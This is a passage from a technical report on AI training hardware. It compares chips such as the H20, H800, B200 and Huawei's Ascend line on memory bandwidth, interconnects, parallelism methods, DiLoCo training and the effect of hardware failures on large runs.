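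Moving from FP16 to FP8 doubles the break-even point and halves the bytes in a multiplication, so the two effects cancel. They don't cancel for work that stays in 16 or 32 bits, such as the optimizer's update. This may be part of what Xu, Banerjee and Gupta mean when they write in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) that low precision shifts bottlenecks toward memory.

Either memory bandwidth or compute can limit the speed of attention, depending on the software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives figures for one attention head, a unit that compares every token (word fragment) with every other, on a text of 4,096 tokens. A simple program writes the full table of comparison scores to HBM and passes over it four times. It moves about 138 MB and does only 62 operations per byte, so an A100 reaches 40% of its peak speed. FlashAttention computes the scores in small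 tiles and never writes the full table to HBM. It moves only 4 MB and does 2,048 operations per byte, so the A100 can run at full speed using less than 8% of its bandwidth.

In the simple program, the H20 can run the step faster than the A100 because it has twice the memory bandwidth, even though its peak speed is less than half the A100's. At 62 operations per byte, the roofline model limits the A100 to about 124 TFLOP/s, while the H20 can reach its full 148 TFLOP/s. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) makes the general point that bandwidth can limit an operation on one GPU while arithmetic limits the same operation on another.

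Memory bandwidth always limits the speed of the optimizer's update, but the update is short. Even if it had to read and write a chip's entire memory once, it would take about 0.05 seconds on an H100 and 0.16 seconds on a 950PR, out of a cycle of perhaps 17 seconds.

Memory bandwidth therefore matters little for pretraining with good software. The Institute for Progress also considers processing speed the usual limit on training. Huawei seems to disagree. Xu assigned the 950DT to training and the 950PR to other work, saying that training needs high bandwidth from both memory and links. But the 950PR has roughly half the arithmetic speed and half the memory bandwidth of the H100, which developers have used for many frontier models, and its break-even point is only about 6% higher. Its ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth would not prevent pretraining, and Huawei's advice makes more sense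 for the stages of training in which the model writes text.

### Why generating text needs bandwidth

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model has to write new attempts after each update instead of reusing old ones, because the update changes the model.

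Models read a prompt quickly because they can process all its tokens at once, in large multiplications like those of pretraining. This stage is called prefill. During decoding, they write one token at a time because each token depends on those before it, so the chips have to read the parameters from memory again for every new token. When a model decodes a single text, each parameter requires about two operations and occupies one or two bytes, which gives one to two operations per byte read. At one operation per byte, an H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s limits it to 3.35 TFLOP/s, about 0.3% of its FP16 peak.

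Writing many texts at once saves memory bandwidth because they share each reading of the parameters. But each text also has its own cache of intermediate results for all its earlier tokens, which the chips have to read again for each new token. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 GB per text at 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000, so it takes about 5.4 GB at 16,000.

Those cache sizes limit how much batching can help. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token. With a batch so large that reading the shared parameters adds almost nothing to the memory traffic per token, the chips would still do only about 26 operations for each byte of a 16,000-token cache. This is below the break-even point of every chip in the table, even the H20. With a 4,000-token cache, the maximum is about 105 operations per byte, so a large enough batch would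 make arithmetic the limit on the H20, but memory bandwidth would still limit the other chips.

The model's design changes this ceiling. Patel and Singh report that a method from DeepSeek makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than it would be if every attention head kept its own. Llama 3 already saves much of that space by letting groups of heads share a cache, so DeepSeek's method would raise its ceiling by far less than tenfold. Mixture-of-experts models have a lower ceiling because they use only some of their parameters for each token and so do less arithmetic.

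Capacity also matters for generation, because a chip with more memory can hold the caches of more texts at once. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and only 43% more bandwidth, but Nvidia reports that it runs language models up to twice as fast, according to the Institute for Progress. The H200's larger memory probably accounts for much of the speedup not explained by bandwidth.

### How much of training is generation

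Measurements from 2025 and 2026 consistently show that generation takes up a large share of RL, and that this share grows as answers get longer.

- *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% at 32,000 tokens or longer.
- *SortedRL* (2026) puts it at up to 70% of the computing resources at 16,000 tokens, and names HBM bandwidth as the main constraint on its speed.
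- *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured 58 to 71% on a 7-billion-parameter model.
- *Rollout Efficiency* measured 49% in its basic test and 58% with longer reasoning.
- In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 81% of a typical step for an 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for a 30-billion-parameter one. In an earlier and much cheaper RL stage, the shares were only 37% and 23%.

GPUs are idle for some of this time because many systems wait for the last answer before they update the model. In *EfficientRollout*'s test of Llama 3.1 8B, 99% of the answers finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. *History Rhymes* found that the GPU that finished first in one step sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Faster memory would remove only part of this idle time, by speeding up the last few answers, which run in small batches. Better scheduling could recover a lot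 of the same time on any chip.

The share of a frontier model's total training that goes to RL is much less certain. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the leading labs were focused on increasing computing for RL. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor used more computing on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model, but this is weak evidence. Epoch AI cautions that public data on RL scaling are scarce and that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the main RL stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all the other fine-tuning, but those figures exclude the base models' pretraining.

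RL's share of a training run depends on whether one counts FLOP or chip time. In its training cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining but 5 to 20% for RL, because RL involves so much generation. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation in RL takes twice as much chip time as one in pretraining. If RL accounted for half of a run's FLOP, it would take two-thirds of the chip time.

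### The H20 and the Ascend 950PR

RL can greatly change how many weaker chips are needed to match one B200. Suppose a run on B200s spends half its time on arithmetic-limited work and half on bandwidth-limited generation. Averaging the last two columns of the roofline table gives about 8.6 H20s per B200, instead of 15.2 for pretraining alone. The ratio for the 950DT falls from 4.5 to about 3.3, while the 950PR's rises slightly, to about 4.8. The H100's stays at 2.3 because it trails the B200 equally in arithmetic and memory bandwidth. These averages assume long answers, and the H20 would do worse with short answers and large batches.

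The Institute for Progress estimated that about 1.46 million H20s would be installed by the end of 2025. Together they would have the FP8 speed of about 220,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.7 million. A developer that owns H20s therefore gets much more out of them by using them for generation and leaving the parameter updates to other chips. Chinese regulators had banned further H20 imports by December 2025, when the Institute wrote.

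The best-known model trained on H20s is Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. According to Gupta and colleagues, the README file published with the model states that Tencent used H20s. The training code used BF16 and servers with eight GPUs each. It also used ZeRO stage 3, a setting of Microsoft's DeepSpeed library that splits the parameters, gradients and optimizer state among many GPUs and can place them in the servers' own memory. Tencent did not use gradient accumulation, and Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the H20's 96 GB of memory.

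Gupta and colleagues present Tencent's 2024 model as evidence that better software can overcome hardware limits. The model shows that H20s can train a large model, but it provides little evidence about the cost. The paper puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, although its peak arithmetic speed is only about a seventh of the H100's. ZeRO addresses a shortage of memory capacity, which isn't the H20's weakness, and it doesn't speed up the arithmetic. In BF16 at 40% utilization, 10,000 H20s would do about 5×10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a hundredth of the reference run. Tencent's success therefore doesn't mean that H20s could pretrain a 2026 frontier model.

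The 950PR has more than three times the H20's arithmetic speed in FP8 but only 40% of its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI infers from the 950PR's specifications and a reported image that it uses memory similar to the cheaper, slower kind found in phones, because Chinese-made HBM is scarce. The older 910C has the same 128 GB of memory as the 950PR and twice the bandwidth. For a developer who can train in FP8, the 950PR is better for pretraining, with a peak speed a third higher, while the 910C is twice as fast at bandwidth-limited generation. The first 950PR card on sale has only 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware.

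Huawei plans to widen the gap in memory bandwidth between its DT and PR chips in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* lists 288 GB at 9.6 TB/s for the 960DT and 192 GB at 2.4 TB/s for the 960PR. Their break-even points in FP8 would be about 208 and 833 operations per byte. Nvidia's Rubin would be about nine times as fast as the 960DT on FP8 arithmetic but have only twice its memory bandwidth. If Huawei delivers the 960DT as announced, the chip would be much closer to Nvidia's in generating text for RL than in pretraining.

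## Links between chips

A trillion-parameter model has to be split across a hundred chips or more, which exchange data throughout training. If the data arrives late, the arithmetic units sit idle, however fast they are. How long they sit idle depends partly on the links and partly on how the software divides the model, because each method sends different data at different times.

### Four ways to divide a model

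In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, and the groups exchange gradients once per update. With the usual method, each chip sends about twice its own share of the gradient. If 286 H100s hold one copy of a trillion-parameter model, each chip's share is about 7 GB in FP16, so it sends about 14 GB. A 400 Gbit/s network adapter carries 50 GB/s, so the transfer takes 0.28 seconds of the reference run's cycle of about 17 seconds. Most of the transfer can overlap with arithmetic, since the chips can send the gradients of the last layers while computing those of earlier layers.

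Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer, so several chips compute parts of the same multiplication. Each chip needs the others' partial results before it can continue, so these exchanges cannot overlap with arithmetic. Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024), in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, count four such exchanges per layer in the forward pass and a similar amount of traffic in the backward pass. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up domain.

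Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. Each chip sends its results only to the chip that holds the next layers, and the backward pass sends data the other way. The scale-out network can usually carry this traffic. The main drawback is idle time, called a bubble, because later chips wait for the first batch and others run out of work while the last batch finishes.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips, so in each mixture-of-experts layer a token's data travels to its experts and the results travel back. Every chip may need to send data to every other chip, which makes this traffic heavy and hard to keep local.

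| Division | What a chip sends | How often | Does it need the scale-up domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for its share of the parameters | Once per update | No |
| Tensor | Partial results of each layer | Several times per layer, in both passes | Yes |
| Pipeline | The output of its last layer | Once per batch slice, in both passes | No |
| Expert | Token data to the experts, and results back | Twice per layer, in both passes | It helps a lot, but software can work around a small domain |

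Large runs combine several of these methods.

### What a slower link costs

Traffic that overlaps with arithmetic costs almost nothing as long as it finishes first. Traffic that can't overlap makes the step longer. If c is its share of the step on the faster links, the new step time, as a multiple of the old one, is:

**(1 − c) + c × (old link speed ÷ new link speed)**

Suppose 20% of a step is communication of this kind, and the links slow from 900 to 400 GB/s, as they did from the H100 to the H800. Communication then takes 2.25 times as long, or 45% of the original step time, while the arithmetic still takes 80%. The step becomes 25% longer, and a cluster that ran at 40% utilization falls to 32%. The same cut would lengthen the step by about 6% if communication were 5% of it, and by half if communication were 40%.

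Gherghescu and colleagues estimated this share for a hypothetical 100-trillion-parameter model on 1.67 million Blackwell chips. They got 5% for an ordinary model and 20% for a mixture-of-experts model. If the fast links were no faster than the scale-out network, the shares would rise to more than 40% and about 75%, respectively. The calculations assume ideal networks and seem to treat Nvidia's 1.8 TB/s, which is the total for both directions, as the speed in one direction. At 0.9 TB/s in each direction, the shares would be about 9% and 22%.

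Most of the 20% is gradient exchange over the scale-out network, which slower links inside a server would not affect. The exchange takes a large share because the model processes only one 32,000-token text between exchanges. Real runs usually process more text per update, so they do more arithmetic for the same gradient traffic.

### Why weaker chips exchange more

Replacing one fast chip with several slow ones leaves the total arithmetic unchanged but can increase the total traffic. The clearest example is tensor parallelism, in which several chips share a layer. If t chips share it, each does 1/t of the multiplications but must still receive nearly all the partial results the others produce. Doubling the number of chips therefore halves each chip's arithmetic but leaves its traffic almost the same.

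In FP16, 7.2 A100s match one B200. A group of A100s with the same total speed as a group of B200s finishes the arithmetic in the same time, but each A100 has to move about as much data as each B200 would, over links a third as fast. If tensor-parallel traffic took 10% of the step on the B200s, it would take three times as long on the A100s and lengthen the step by 20%. Each B200 chip-hour would then take about 8.6 A100 chip-hours to replace, up from 7.2. The real loss would probably be larger, because A100s come in scale-up domains of eight, and a bigger group would have to use the slower network between domains.

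Data parallelism has a milder version of the problem. A cluster of weaker chips usually holds more copies of the model, so each copy processes less text per update but still exchanges a full gradient. For expert and pipeline traffic, the total depends mainly on how much text the run processes, and a larger number of chips shares the load. There the useful measure is link bandwidth per unit of arithmetic speed:

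| Chip | Link, one way (TB/s) | Link per PFLOP/s in FP16 (TB/s) | Chips in a scale-up domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 8 |
| H20 | 0.45 | 3.0 | 8 |
| H100 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 8 |
| H800 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.39 | 0.52 | 384 |
| B200 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 8, or 72 in the rack version |
| Rubin | 1.5 (1.8 as first announced) | 0.38 (0.45 at 1.8 TB/s) | 72 |

By this ratio, most of the older and weaker chips are better connected than a B200, but the ratio doesn't account for how many chips each link reaches. For tensor parallelism, the speed of each chip's own link matters, not the ratio. The H800 is the worst on both measures.

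The number of chips also limits how large a run can get. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that data movement starts to reduce utilization significantly in three-month runs above about 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the same research, puts the limit for efficient runs at 2×10^28. That is 10 to 20 times the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra. Faster links between servers would raise the limit to around 10^30. These theoretical estimates assume 2024 hardware. A cluster of weaker chips should reach its limit at a smaller run size, since it needs more chips for the same run.

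### The H800 and DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-documented case of a large model trained on chips with deliberately slowed links. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. The H800 does FP8 and FP16 arithmetic as fast as the H100, but Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between chips in a server, from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions. Nvidia also cut the chip's speed in FP64, a format for scientific simulation that matters little for AI.

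Each H800 could send 200 GB/s to the other chips in its server over NVLink, or about 160 in practice. It could send 50 GB/s to other servers over InfiniBand, a fast network for computing clusters, or about 40 in practice. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek gave each server eight InfiniBand adapters to compensate for the slow NVLink. Nvidia's own H100 servers also have eight, so the H800s had no advantage over H100s between servers. An H800's bandwidth within its server was four times its bandwidth to other servers, compared with nine times for an H100.

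DeepSeek designed both the model and the software around these numbers:

- **No tensor parallelism in training.** Zhao and colleagues considered it inefficient on such slow NVLink. To fit the model without it, DeepSeek saved memory elsewhere, for example by storing some activations in FP8 and the optimizer's running averages in BF16.
- **A pipeline combined with expert parallelism.** DeepSeek split the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers.
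- **A limit on where tokens go.** Each token uses eight of those experts, and in the worst case they would sit in eight different servers. DeepSeek restricted the choice to experts in at most four. The sending chip transmits the token's data once to each of those servers over InfiniBand, and NVLink then forwards it to the right chips, so the slow network carries at most half the worst-case traffic.
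- **Shorter messages.** Chips send token data to the experts in FP8, which halves its size compared with BF16. The results come back in BF16 because they need more precision.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), sending data to and from the model's experts on other servers would have taken about as long as the arithmetic, so without overlap the chips would have computed for only about half of each step. DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, which cuts the work into pieces and pairs a forward piece with a backward piece, so that one can compute while the other communicates. DeepSeek reports that nearly all the communication then overlaps with computation.

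DeepSeek's methods for hiding communication delays took up computing capacity and memory. The H800 has 132 small processors that share its work, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them, about 15%, for moving data. Its training schedule, DualPipe, also keeps two copies of the parameters in memory because it runs in two directions. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that later work found the two-way schedule unnecessary.

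Zhao and colleagues measured 432 TFLOP/s per chip, or 43.7% of the FP16 peak. The share falls to 38.9% if one excludes the half of the attention calculation that a language model doesn't need. Most of the arithmetic was in FP8, and 432 TFLOP/s is only about 22% of the FP8 peak. Each update took 19.9 seconds, including about 2 seconds of pipeline bubble.

These utilization figures are close to the 40% that the reference run assumes, so slow links did not ruin the run. They don't show how much DeepSeek lost by using H800s instead of H100s, because nobody has published a run of the same model on H100s. Much of the design deals with the InfiniBand network, where the two chips are equal, so an H100 cluster would have needed much of the same engineering, although faster NVLink might have made tensor parallelism worthwhile.

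DeepSeek reported that the whole run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, with 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, this comes to $5.576 million, which is the source of the widely repeated $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes training the DeepSeek-R1 series model that supplied reasoning examples for post-training. Because the figure is GPU-hours multiplied by a rental price, it does not include staff or the price DeepSeek paid for its cluster.

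The run was also small by 2026 standards. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at its figure of about 250 billion operations per token took about 3.7×10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/135 of the reference run. At the speed DeepSeek measured, the reference run would need about 134,000 H800s for 100 days, 65 times as many as DeepSeek used. DeepSeek's network design could have supported 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept the cluster at just over 2,000. It is unknown whether 134,000 chips would achieve the same utilization.

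DeepSeek's requests to chip makers show which workarounds it found most burdensome. It wants a separate processor for network traffic, so that arithmetic units don't have to do that work, a single system for traffic inside and outside the server, and chips that compress messages in hardware. DeepSeek tested a logarithmic 8-bit format that was more accurate than FP8, but did not use it because converting numbers to and from it could add 50 to 100% to the communication overhead.

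### Nvidia's racks and Huawei's larger domains

A larger scale-up domain removes the need for some of these workarounds. DeepSeek's 64-chip expert group had to span eight servers. The same group would fit inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, whose links are nine times as fast as those leaving the rack. It would also fit inside Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, where each chip can send data eight times as fast as over DeepSeek's InfiniBand.

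| System | Chips | Link per chip, one way (TB/s) | Full speed between any two chips? | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell rack | 72 | 0.9 | Yes | Shipping |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Yes | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 into the network | No | Planned for late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 into the network | No | Planned for late 2027 |
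| Nvidia Rubin Ultra system | 576 | 1.8 | Not stated | Reportedly 2028 |

The CloudMatrix makes up for weak chips by using more of them. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a system with twelve racks of 32 Ascend 910Cs each and four more racks for the switches that connect them. The system has five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, each about a third as fast. Its total FP16 speed of 300 PFLOP/s is almost double that of Nvidia's rack, and it has 3.6 times the memory capacity. It also draws about four times the power and needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which introduce additional failures.

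The CloudMatrix has higher totals, but each of its chips sends data less than half as fast as a Blackwell. That matters for tensor parallelism, where adding chips doesn't reduce the traffic each one handles. Expert parallelism suits the system better, because its traffic spreads over more links as the group grows and because 910Cs have slightly more link bandwidth per unit of arithmetic speed than Blackwells.

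In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, and Epoch AI says the same of the CloudMatrix. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips, so its planned 8,192-chip SuperPoD connects them in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in total. Neighboring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

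The SuperPoD's 1 TB/s per chip and Blackwell's 0.9 TB/s measure different things. Huawei's number is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and it doesn't guarantee that data reaches a given chip at that rate. To judge the system, one would need its pairwise bandwidth, which is the speed between pairs of chips at different distances, and its bisection bandwidth, which is the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half. Nvidia's rack can send about 32 TB/s from one half to the other, because 36 chips can each send 0.9 TB/s. If the SuperPoD worked the same way, it would reach about 4,100 TB/s, but Epoch AI found that Huawei has not published either measurement.

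Epoch AI argues that a very large domain helps only when software can keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Its main example is wide expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over many chips. Each chip then holds and runs fewer experts, which partly makes up for its slow arithmetic. Epoch AI adds that this traffic consists of very small messages, so a chip's message rate would matter more than its bandwidth. It cites a Huawei claim that 96% of these messages are two bytes long.

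The two-byte figure is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's account of the data sent to experts. DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as a list of about 7,000 numbers, so sending one token to one expert takes about 7 KB in FP8. Huawei may be counting the many small control signals that accompany such transfers. If most of the bytes travel in messages of several kilobytes, bandwidth between distant chips still matters, and so do the missing measurements.

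Fast domains also help with the text generation that takes up much of reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues calculated the maximum generation speed for a model like DeepSeek-V3, assuming that each chip holds one expert and that communication is the only limit. Each text could grow by at most about 67 tokens per second over 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand, and about 1,200 over the links in a 72-chip Blackwell rack. Both figures are theoretical, but the gap suggests that a developer with small domains would lose more speed in generation than in DeepSeek's kind of pretraining, where software can keep most of the traffic from slowing the work.

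Nvidia has less reason to build something like the SuperPoD because, as Somala and Bye point out, its chips are fast enough that communication-heavy work fits on fewer of them. Nvidia is still enlarging its domains, to 576 chips with Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's systems could credibly narrow the gap with Nvidia's in practice, depending partly on Huawei's less mature software, but sees too little evidence from real workloads to assume they close it.

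### Exchanging less often

Developers can also reduce the traffic between chips. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. In ordinary data parallelism, all copies of the model exchange gradients at every update. In DiLoCo, each copy trains separately on its own text for many updates, and then the copies average the changes in their parameters since the shared starting point. A second optimizer applies the average to the shared model, and every copy restarts from the result. Exchanging every 100 updates instead of every update cuts total traffic about a hundredfold.

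In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 across several sites. Ordinary data parallelism needed about 324 Gbit/s of bandwidth for the chips to spend half their time computing. DiLoCo needed 49 Gbit/s with an exchange every 10 updates and 4.3 Gbit/s with one every 100.

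However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them gives a worse update than frequent exchange would. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as the central limitation, because longer intervals save communication but produce worse models. Adding more copies also makes the model worse.

Charles and colleagues measured the second effect by training models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters with an exchange every 30 updates. The table gives the change in prediction error compared with ordinary training on the same amount of text. The last column converts the error at 2.4 billion parameters into an equivalent amount of computing, using the paper's fitted curve for how error falls as models grow.

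| Copies | 35 million parameters | 2.4 billion | 10 billion | Computing needed for equal error, at 2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.2% | about 3% less |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% | about 6% more |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | not given | about 25% more |

Error falls very slowly as training grows, so reducing it by even a small percentage takes a lot of computing. The penalty shrinks as models get larger, and with two copies it disappears. But with four copies, it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. Charles and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for the 10-billion-parameter model, so better tuning might have reduced the penalty.

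Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates a larger loss from the same experiments. It finds that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the computing, so training needs about 1.5 times as much. Part of the difference arises because this estimate uses DiLoCo with a single copy as its baseline, which does slightly better than ordinary training. Extending the trend to 10,000 copies gives a factor of about six, although Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation. A developer joining a handful of large clusters would be at the low end of this range.

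Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into pieces and exchanges them at different times, which spreads out the traffic and lets the chips keep computing during the exchange. Epoch AI estimates that combining these methods with 4-bit messages cuts traffic about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

In April 2026 Google published a version in which the copies no longer wait for one another, because a central program merges updates from whichever copies are ready. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that eight copies matched ordinary training on text and image benchmarks at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Benchmark scores are less sensitive than prediction error, so random variation between runs could easily hide a 1% gap in error. The design also lets different generations of chips train the same model.

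*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The connections ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism. Earlier, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, kept chips on two continents computing 90 to 95% of the time while training a much smaller model.

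DiLoCo reduces the gradient exchange between copies of a model, so a developer with older chips could use several clusters of H100s or H800s in different places for the same run. It does not reduce tensor or expert traffic inside a copy. Each cluster still has to be large enough to hold the model and connected well enough to train it, and the H800's slow NVLink is as much of a handicap as before.

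Public tests are also far from frontier scale. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest pretraining runs spread over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4. It considers much larger runs technically feasible because developers have not yet combined all the known ways of saving bandwidth. Companies that can build one large site have so far had little need for such runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but Epoch AI expects developers to expand single sites to several gigawatts first.

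## Failures, slow chips and mixed clusters

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning every chip waits for the slowest one before the next update. A single chip that slows down or stops therefore delays the whole run, even on a well-connected cluster. A run on weaker chips needs more of them, so at least one is more likely to be slow or stopped.

### Waiting for the slowest chip

Suppose each chip has a 1-in-100,000 chance of pausing for five seconds during an update, perhaps because it overheats or briefly loses its network link. If the reference run used 64,000 B200s in FP16, at least one would pause in about 47% of updates. With 464,000 A100s, at least one would pause in 99%. A 17-second update would take 14% longer on average with the B200s and 29% longer with the A100s, even though the two types of chip are equally reliable.

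Slow chips can be hard to find. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a slow chip often looked like a communication problem. Training speed also varied by 1 to 2% over the day because the chips lowered their clock speeds in the midday heat.

### How often a cluster fails

When a chip stops altogether, a synchronous run usually stops with it, and every chip has to go back to the last saved copy of the model. If chips fail independently and at a constant rate, the cluster's mean time between failures is:

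**M = m ÷ N**

Here m is the mean time between failures for one chip and N is the number of chips. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours. That is one per 51,000 chip-hours, so m is nearly six years. This figure includes everything that stopped the run, even software bugs, but Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At this rate, the 464,000 A100s would stop about every 7 minutes and the 64,000 B200s about every 48 minutes.

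Other runs had very different failure rates. *Chameleon* (2025) reports about 110 faults in two months for Meta's earlier model OPT-175B, and *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports one or two GPU failures a week for the open model BLOOM. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for two larger Meta clusters. The last column converts each rate to chip-hours per interruption, assuming eight chips per server where Meta counted servers.

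| Run | Chips | Reported rate | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | about 110 in two months | 13,000 |
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 a week (GPU failures only) | 32,000 to 65,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 |
| Later Meta run | about 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | about 100,000 | one every 18 minutes | 30,000 |

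The 464,000 A100s would stop every 11 minutes at the best of these rates and every 2 minutes at the worst. The formula is only approximate, though. Between the last two rows, the number of chips triples but the number of interruptions rises almost ninefold, from about 9 a day to 80. Interruptions can also grow more slowly than the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) reports that a 1,024-chip job at Meta failed every 7.9 hours on average, so the Llama 3 run, with 16 times as many chips, failed only about 2.5 times as often. Operators probably screen and maintain the chips for their largest runs more carefully.

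### How often to save

To limit the damage from failures, the chips regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimizer's state. Saving takes a time δ, and the run saves after every τ of work. A failure can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average the chips have to redo half an interval. The share of time lost is therefore:

**δ ÷ τ + τ ÷ (2M)**

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second, and the sum is smallest when the two are equal:

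**τ = √(2δM), with a loss of √(2δ ÷ M)**

This is the Young–Daly rule. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) credits Young with the approximation and Daly with refining it to include recovery time.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* applies the rule to Llama 3. If saving takes 2.5 seconds and the run fails every three hours, the run should save about every four minutes and would lose 2.1% of its time. Meta reports only that the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. The formula leaves out the time to restart after each failure, and planned maintenance also interrupted the run at least once a day.

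Checkpoints take much longer when storage is slow. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes checkpoints to remote storage that take 30 to 40 minutes every three hours. Developers can avoid most of this delay by copying the data to local memory first and sending it to storage while training continues. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) represents this with a factor for how much work the machine still does during a save.

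### Where the rule breaks down

The rule works only if saving and restarting both take much less time than the gap between failures. Restarting is the bigger problem for large clusters because it takes longer as the cluster grows. Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart took up to 10 minutes with about 98,000 H100s. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first update after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

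A cluster that restarts completely after every failure makes progress only if no failure has occurred in the last R minutes, where R is the restart time. If failures occur at random times, the probability of this is e^(−R/M), where M is the mean time between failures. The table shows this probability multiplied by the share of time left after saving and redoing lost work, assuming Llama 3's failure rate, 2.5-second saves and 10-minute restarts.

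| Chips for the reference run in FP16 | Time between failures | Best time between saves | Lost to saving and redone work | Time left for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 B200s | 48 min | 2.0 min | 4% | 78% |
| 146,000 H100s | 21 min | 1.3 min | 6% | 58% |
| 192,000 Ascend 910Cs | 16 min | 1.1 min | 7% | 49% |
| 464,000 A100s | 7 min | 0.7 min | 11% | 19% |

Buying more chips makes up for this only up to a point, because each one adds failures. Total output peaks when the time between failures equals the restart time, at about 300,000 chips with these numbers. At that point, the cluster does only as much work as 110,000 chips that never stop. If the 40% utilization holds only while the cluster is running, no number of A100s could finish the reference run in 100 days this way. H100s could not do it in FP16 either, but they could in FP8, where the run needs only 73,000 of them.

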